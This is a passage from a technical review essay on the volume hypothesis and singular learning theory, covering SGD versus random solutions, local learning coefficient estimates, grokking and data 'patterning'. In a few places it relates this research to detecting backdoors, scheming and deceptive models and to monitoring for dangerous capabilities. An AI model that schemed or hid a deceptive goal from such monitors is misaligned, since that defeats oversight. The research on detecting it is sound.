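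When a reader questioned this step, Wentworth replied that it was "embarrassingly plausible" that he had made a sign error and that the whole argument was wrong. He wondered whether he had held the wrong quantities fixed. A proposed repair uses the inverse of the Hessian, which for a normal distribution is the covariance matrix. A larger determinant of the inverse means a larger basin. If we fix the diagonal entries of the inverse, which measure how far each parameter ranges within the basin, the same degree of interaction makes the basin 3.2 times smaller. But keeping those ranges fixed requires raising the diagonal entries of the Hessian from 2 to about 20.5. Interactions can therefore broaden or narrow the basin, depending on what we hold constant, and the repair includes no reason to think that modular and non-modular networks differ in the way it requires.

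### Trained networks and random solutions

As evidence that training a network samples from the Bayesian posterior, Wentworth cited *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In that paper, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a million networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and trained on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. The researchers recorded each network's answers on 100 test images, then drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates the posterior of a very wide network.

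A set of 100 yes-or-no questions has about 10³⁰ possible answer patterns, yet 913 patterns that both methods found made up 97.70% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Only about one pattern in 10²⁵ has three errors or fewer, so the posterior must be very heavily weighted toward good solutions.

The agreement is real but less striking than the number of patterns suggests, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will therefore give similar probabilities for whole patterns, and most of these images were easy. Another limitation is that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, whose training follows the neural tangent kernel instead of sampling the posterior. When the researchers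 also sampled from the tangent kernel, the samples missed patterns that made up about a third of the SGD results. Their actual networks were closer to the posterior than to the linearized training that should replace it at infinite width.

"Guess-and-check" avoids the Gaussian approximation. It repeatedly draws random parameters and keeps only those that classify every training example correctly, which gives exact samples from the posterior. Chiang and colleagues, who named the volume hypothesis, reported that these samples generalize about as well as networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on an unusual choice of starting weights.

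Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as every training example is classified correctly, and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% when it started from the large weights and 96.3% when it started from weights of the usual size. Guess-and-check averaged 82.8%, and smaller weights made no difference to it, because rescaling a layer of these networks does not change which class they predict.

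Random solutions did far better than the 50% expected by chance, so volume explains much of the generalization here. But SGD did more than 13 percentage points better than random solutions, which it could not have done by sampling from the posterior. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from solutions that guess-and-check had found, it improved almost all of them. Widening the networks helped SGD but mostly did not help guess-and-check. Deepening them generally hurt guess-and-check, and either hurt SGD or made little difference to it.

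These experiments used at most 32 training images and only two classes, because guess-and-check quickly needs too many tries. Random labeling gets all 32 images right about once in 4 billion tries, and each further image doubles that number.

### Larger training sets

Methods from statistical physics can handle more data. *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through parameter space that avoids combinations of training loss and test accuracy it has already visited often. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, how strongly it avoids each one gives the volume of parameter space with that combination. On four tasks, the most common kind of solution at low training loss generally matched or beat SGD's solutions on new data.

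This is good evidence that well-generalizing solutions can fill most of the low-loss region. It is weaker evidence for Wentworth's claim about training, because SGD fell short of the typical solution, and it should have matched it if it sampled from the posterior. Some of the networks were also very small. The digit classifier had 362 parameters and trained on only 250 images, but matching ten target outputs per image would impose 2,500 conditions, far more than the number of parameters. In a separate regression experiment, the advantage of typical solutions shrank as the networks got wider and disappeared at a width of 1,000, when the network had more than a million parameters.

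Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that these results differed from those of Peleg and Hein because of the amount of data. They applied a related sampling method to image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each of which could only be +1 or −1. The classifiers sorted images into ten classes, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For the smallest network, Pakman and colleagues found these test accuracies:

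| Data | Training images | Typical random solution | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Between 30 and 300 images, SGD's lead shrank for all three architectures on both data sets. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in three of the six cases and grew slightly in the other three. At 600 images, SGD was still ahead by 6.7 to 11.7 percentage points.

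The lead may shrink partly because it is measured in percentage points, which leaves less room for a gap as both accuracies rise. On MNIST, the typical random solution for the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. So it is plausible that volume matters more with more data, but 600 images are too few to show that the advantage of training eventually disappears. Networks with binary weights also have no continuous solution surface, so these results show how common good solutions are, but not whether training moves along a ridge as Wentworth describes.

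### Wide and deep networks

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that the volume hypothesis can fail in a setting where a network has to reconstruct a matrix from fewer measurements than the matrix has entries. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that a few columns determine all the others, so it is possible to infer the missing information. The network's estimate is a product of weight matrices, possibly with a nonlinear function between them.

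Their first theorem covers linear networks and those with antisymmetric activation functions such as tanh. As the width grows, guess-and-check does no better on unseen measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data, because the product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Knowing some measurements of such a matrix gives no information about measurements orthogonal to them. Gradient descent from a small random start, however, provably recovers the target matrix in the linear two-layer case, given suitable measurements.

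This theorem uses the same kind of infinite-width prior as the Gaussian process in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, where random solutions generalized well. The results probably differ because of the inputs. Images of the same digit resemble each other, so a wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. In the matrix problem, the inputs are orthogonal to one another, so there is no similarity between them to help random solutions generalize.

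Alexander and colleagues proved the opposite for depth. If the network is linear, its random weights are suitably normalized and the true matrix has rank one, the probability that guess-and-check fails shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. A product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so deep networks favor the right kind of solution before any data is used. This is a clear example of volume having the effect the hypothesis claims, but the true matrix has exactly the structure that depth favors. Peleg and Hein's image classifiers had no such match built in, and they got worse with depth.

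The result about width also does not fully cover Wentworth's case, because it fixes a tolerance for the training loss and then lets the width grow, while Wentworth conditions on a perfect fit. The main theorem does not rule out that, at any given width, random solutions would generalize if the tolerance were strict enough. A further theorem addresses this, but under more restrictive assumptions.

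### Weaker versions of the hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is essentially Wentworth's claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, and they consider it likely false for real networks. Even in a quadratic basin, gradient descent shrinks the spread of parameters exponentially faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, so the resulting distribution generally does not have the posterior's shape.

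The second version allows for this. It says that the probability of ending in a given basin is proportional to the basin's total prior volume, however training distributes the endpoints within it. The third is weaker still. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)],

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the probability that a random initialization falls in it, and D = P/V measures how strongly training favors it beyond its volume. The third hypothesis says that the volume term is larger than the other one. For example, if A has 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of B, SGD could favor points in B by a factor of 10⁴⁰ and still almost always end in A.

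Scherlis and Belrose endorse this version only for suitable choices of A and B. It fails in Peleg and Hein's experiments if A is the set of poor solutions and B is the set of very accurate ones, because random sampling usually finds solutions in A and SGD usually finds solutions in B.

Researchers also mean different things by "volume". Pakman and colleagues count every solution with a given test accuracy, wherever it lies. Scherlis and Belrose instead measure a neighborhood around one trained network. They move away from the network in random directions until its predictions change by more than a small threshold, and they compute the volume from these distances. They measure the change by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The neighborhood extends very far in a few directions, which account for most of its volume, so plain random sampling badly underestimates it.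 To reduce the error, they sample flatter directions more often, using gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already stores.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that the probability of a random initialization landing in the trained network's neighborhood is one in 10^(3.6×10⁸). That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than ten times the 3.6 bits that GPT-style models can apparently store. The true probability may be much higher, since the method tends to underestimate volume even with the improved sampling. The method also counts only points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the neighborhood, so it would miss most of a long, curved ridge.

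Scherlis and Belrose then tested whether networks that generalize badly have smaller neighborhoods. They trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each, one normally and one with an extra term in the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached low training loss, but the second generalized worse and ended with a smaller neighborhood. The difference was visible even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. But for much of training the second network had the larger neighborhood, and its neighborhood became the smaller one only after around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

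Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates could help detect backdoors or scheming, but a network trained to give wrong answers is much easier to detect than a deceptive one. The size of the final neighborhood also doesn't measure how often SGD ends there. For that, they suggest measuring the volume of the starting points from which training leads to a given behavior, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces it.

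## What singular learning theory adds and corrects

If the solution surface has k − N dimensions everywhere, dimension can't explain why training ends at one perfect solution rather than another. Extra flat directions can make a basin vastly larger, but by this count every solution has the same number of them.

In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), on which Wentworth gave feedback, Vivek Hebbar looked for solutions with more flat directions than the count requires. The surface has at most k − rank(J) dimensions, where J is the Jacobian, whose rows are the gradients of the training outputs. It can therefore have more than k − N dimensions only if those rows are linearly dependent, meaning that some examples repeat conditions that others already impose.

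Hebbar argued that this usually happens when a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. Suppose 50 training inputs with the same label produce identical activations at some layer. The rest of the network treats them identically, so their gradients can differ only in the parameters before that layer. If there are 20 such parameters, the 50 gradients span at most 21 dimensions, and at least 29 of the 50 conditions are redundant to first order.

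He expected higher-dimensional surfaces to attract training from a larger region of parameter space. But in networks with about 20 parameters and 4 data points, dimension was a poor predictor of which solution training found. In other tests on very small data sets, more surplus parameters made reduced-rank solutions less likely. Hebbar guessed that ordinary solutions had become more available, which could outweigh any size advantage of each reduced-rank solution.

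Spencer Becker-Kahn objected in the comments that the mathematics consisted of standard facts about smooth functions, so it would be surprising if it revealed something about deep learning in particular. He also doubted that low rank always indicates information loss, and warned that "information loss" could become just another name for low rank. Low rank does not guarantee a larger solution surface. For example, if the output is θ₁² + θ₂² and the label is 0, the only solution is θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where the Jacobian has rank 0. Hebbar later said that the post had not held up well.

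### Measuring how fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory (SLT), which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with such cases by measuring volume directly. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant, and m is a whole number that adds a slowly changing correction when it exceeds 1. Apart from that correction, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A smaller λ therefore means more volume once ε is small enough.

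Losses with two parameters are enough to show how λ differs from dimension and curvature. The table gives four such losses on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, with the Hessian evaluated at the origin.

| Loss | Rank of Hessian | λ | Share of square with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Share below 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| θ₁² + θ₂² | 2 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| θ₁² | 1 | 1/2 | 1% | 0.01% |
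| θ₁²θ₂² | 0 | 1/2 (m = 2) | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| θ₁⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 10% | 1% |

For the loss θ₁² + θ₂², the low-loss region is a disk of area πε, so λ = 1. For θ₁², it is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2, and for θ₁⁴ the strip has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The loss in the crossing-lines example, θ₁²θ₂², is below ε when |θ₁θ₂| < √ε. That region has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 with an extra logarithmic factor.

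The losses θ₁² and θ₁⁴ have the same solutions, the line θ₁ = 0, so the dimension of the solution set can't distinguish them. The last two losses both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, so curvature can't distinguish those two. In a purely quadratic valley, λ is half the rank of the Hessian, but that rule would give zero for both of these losses.

Near a smooth surface defined by N independent conditions, the loss behaves like a sum of N squares in the directions leading away from the surface. Each square contributes a factor of √ε to the volume, so λ = N/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a more general version: λ is half the rank of the Jacobian if that rank is constant nearby. This condition excludes cases like θ₁² + θ₂². On Wentworth's surface, though, every full-rank solution has λ =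 N/2, so the solutions are tied again, and only the constant c, which depends on the nonzero curvatures, distinguishes them.

### From volume to probability

A Bayesian learner with n examples weights each parameter setting by its prior times exp(−nL), where L is the average loss per example, measured as negative log-probability. Most of the weight near a minimum comes from settings within roughly 1/n of the lowest loss, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), ignoring logarithms. The negative logarithm of a region's total weight is its free energy,

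F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is now the loss at the minimum. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

If two solutions have equal loss but their λ differs by 10, then at n = 1,000,000 their free energies differ by 10 × 13.8, or about 138 nats (units of natural logarithm). That makes the one with the smaller λ 10⁶⁰ times as probable. But if the other solution's loss is lower by 0.001 per example, its free energy drops by 1,000 nats at the same n, which makes it far more probable instead. With that difference in loss, the solution with the smaller λ is more probable only up to about 117,000 examples. After that the other solution is more probable, and SLT researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

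The formula omits log c and the effect of the prior because they don't grow with n, but they can be large. Doubling the valley's width in each of 1,000 constrained directions changes the free energy by 693 nats, five times the effect of the gap in λ.

### Training loss and expected loss

Wentworth's surface depends on a fixed training set, and each new example can shrink it. SLT instead studies the parameters that minimize the *expected* loss, which is the average loss over all the data the source could produce. This set of parameters stays the same as the training set grows.

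Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its only training example has x = (1, 0). The example fixes θ₁ and leaves θ₂ free, so the training loss has a line of solutions and λ = 1/2. Further examples with other inputs will also fix θ₂, and the expected loss has λ = 1. But if the model predicts θ₁θ₂x, the solutions form a curve that no amount of data can reduce to a point, because all the points on it make the same predictions for every x.

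Having more parameters than conditions is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the degeneracy that matters in SLT. So SLT may be relevant to large language models, whose training data usually impose more conditions than the models have parameters. It also means we can't substitute Wentworth's count of k − N free directions directly into the free energy formula. SLT's main results hold for a fixed number of parameters as the data grow without bound, while Wentworth assumed far more parameters than data.

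### The dispute over generalization

Jesse Hoogland, who has promoted SLT among alignment researchers, argued that neural networks generalize because they can reduce their effective number of parameters. A network that needs only some of its neurons can vary the rest freely, so simple functions should have small λ and high posterior probability. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out in a comment that the expected error of Bayesian predictions approaches λ/n. In the earlier example with a million examples, a gap of 10 in λ would change this error by only 0.00001 nats per prediction, even though it produces posterior odds of 10⁶⁰.

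In *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023), Joar Skalse denied that any of this explains generalization in neural networks. He argued that classical learning theory already shows that many learners generalize given unlimited data, so the puzzle is why neural networks do so with limited data. He said the answer must depend on which functions the parameters represent and how much parameter space each function takes up. He constructed a learner with 15 parameters that satisfies SLT's assumptions but can prefer a complicated polynomial to a simpler one that fits equally well. Forré replied, correctly, that λ does depend on how parameters map to functions, but this supports Skalse's narrower point that a small λ need not mean a simple function.

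Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, thought it came close to explaining how overparameterized models *can* generalize, subject to questions about finite data and whether SGD behaves like Bayesian learning. But he thought it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular usually *do*. Skalse replied that this was "basically exactly" his criticism. Murfet also agreed that some introductions to SLT had given readers the wrong impression, and said he saw more value in using it to study phase transitions and the structures that emerge during training. Both sides expected small λ to correlate with simplicity in neural networks, so their remaining disagreement was mostly about how much SLT helps explain this.

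*My impression of singular learning theory* raises the question of what singular points add to a simpler theory, which counts how many parameter settings produce each function and assumes that SGD finds functions in proportion to that count. A commenter answered that, as data grow, volume concentrates at special points such as the crossing in θ₁²θ₂², but saw no reason why SGD would tend toward them. The author asked why the location would matter, since every point on the crossing lines gives the same function. Another participant replied that it could matter if training stops early, because a small error near the crossing changes the output much less than the same error far out on one of the lines.

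As the loss threshold falls, the low-loss region slowly concentrates around the crossing. The central square where both parameters are between −0.1 and 0.1 contains 18% of the region with loss below 10⁻⁴, and 55% of the region with loss below 10⁻⁸. The example also partly answers the question about SGD. From (1.5, −1), gradient descent with very small steps ends at about (1.12, 0), far from the crossing. Persistent label noise makes the parameters drift to the crossing, but only because the crossing is the flattest solution, which is the broad-basin explanation the commenter already accepted.

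Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* challenges the theory even as an account of Bayesian learning. It argues that the theory's formulas may need far more data than any real network is trained on, in the worst case exponentially more than the number of parameters. The formulas also require exact singularities. For example, the loss θ₁⁴ + 10⁻⁶θ₁² has a true λ of 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But it dominates only at losses below about 10⁻¹², so with a million examples the posterior would behave almost as if λ were 1/4.

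Vaintrob also considers approximating a network's weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. The singular values of real weight matrices tend to fall gradually, with no clear gap between the important ones and those that are practically zero. When they do, he finds that SLT gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. He still values the experimental work by SLT researchers, but thinks their measurements describe the low-loss region at a particular scale and do not confirm the theory's account of singularities.

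### Estimating λ in trained networks

Computing V(ε) directly is impractical for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, instead run a noisy version of SGD from the trained parameters θ*, with an extra term that pulls the parameters back toward θ*. They estimate λ as

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the samples − loss at θ*),

where β = 1/log n controls how far the samples spread. In a direction where the loss rises quadratically, the noise raises the average loss by about 1/(2nβ), which adds 1/2 to the estimate. A direction where it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a completely flat one adds nothing. These are the same contributions as in the two-parameter examples.

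The estimates of λ were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters and no nonlinear activation functions, where the true values are known. Lau and colleagues then trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though training loss reached zero in most runs. The true λ of these networks is unknown, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing similar networks.

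Ji and colleagues tested whether the LLC adds anything to ordinary curvature in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They studied its 144 attention heads and other components at 154 points during training, using the task of choosing the correct closing bracket in a nested sequence. With standard settings, the sampler moved weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighborhood of the trained network. When they kept only the samples where predictions stayed nearly the same, curvature accounted for almost the entire LLC estimate. In their main check, fourth-order effects added a median of 0.03%.

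Even the curvature part did not converge to a single λ. The count of constrained directions should eventually stabilize as the noise decreases, but it kept growing because the curvatures had no clear gap between large and small, which is the difficulty Vaintrob described. At the scales Ji and colleagues could measure, the estimate is better understood as an effective number of constrained directions than as the exponent in Watanabe's theorem.

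LLC estimates could still help alignment researchers see which parts of a model matter without first working out what each part does. At the end of training, removing components with higher LLC estimates tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, so the method is far from a general monitor for new or dangerous capabilities.

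Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found a clearer difference between the LLC and curvature in two-layer networks trained to add numbers modulo a prime. These networks grok, meaning that they fit their training data early but start to predict well on new inputs only much later. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated λ fell from a peak as accuracy on new inputs rose, although training accuracy hardly changed. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues followed the same path at first, but after the networks had generalized it began to rise while λ continued to fall. The valley therefore became steeper in some directions even as its effective number of constrained directions shrank.

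Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one with smaller λ, but their formulas do not predict a fall for this network. With a prime of 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, they put λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorization, and at about 80,900 for a typical generalizing solution that uses every neuron. The memorization range assumes a frozen first layer, so the numbers are not directly comparable, and a generalizing solution that uses fewer neurons would have a smaller λ. They also say that the link between posterior probability and SGD remains unproven. The result is useful for alignment because a measurement made only on training data can reveal an internal change that training accuracy does not show. The measurement does not show whether the change is desirable, because a network that has found a simple solution may still have the wrong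 goal.

### Choosing which solution forms

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used λ to choose training data that would favor one solution over another. They trained transformers to recognize correctly nested parentheses. The training data left out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting the parentheses. Testing the network on the excluded sequences shows which rule it learned.

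Wang and Murfet took networks that had learned each rule and estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change λ. They generated more examples of the kinds whose effects on λ differed most between the two solutions, and trained 100 new networks on each data set. With the original data, average accuracy on the excluded sequences was 31%, since most networks had learned to count. Adding sequences that were correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end reduced average accuracy to 0.4%, and all 100 networks learned to count. As intended, these examples had raised λ for the nesting solution and barely changed it for counting.

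A second data set raised average accuracy to 49.7%, so more networks learned the nesting rule. The added sequences had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and Wang and Murfet expected them to raise λ for counting. Instead, λ fell for both solutions, but it fell more for nesting, so the relative change still favored nesting. The failed prediction shows that their method, which assumes small changes to the data, can be unreliable for larger ones.

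The choice between the two rules resembles the choice between an intended and a deceptive model. Both rules gave the same answers on all the added examples, but those examples changed which rule the networks learned. Wang and Murfet assume that SGD finds what the posterior favors. They call this a hypothesis and regard these results as further evidence for it. They also needed networks that had already learned each rule and test sequences that could tell the rules apart, and researchers trying to prevent deception may have neither.
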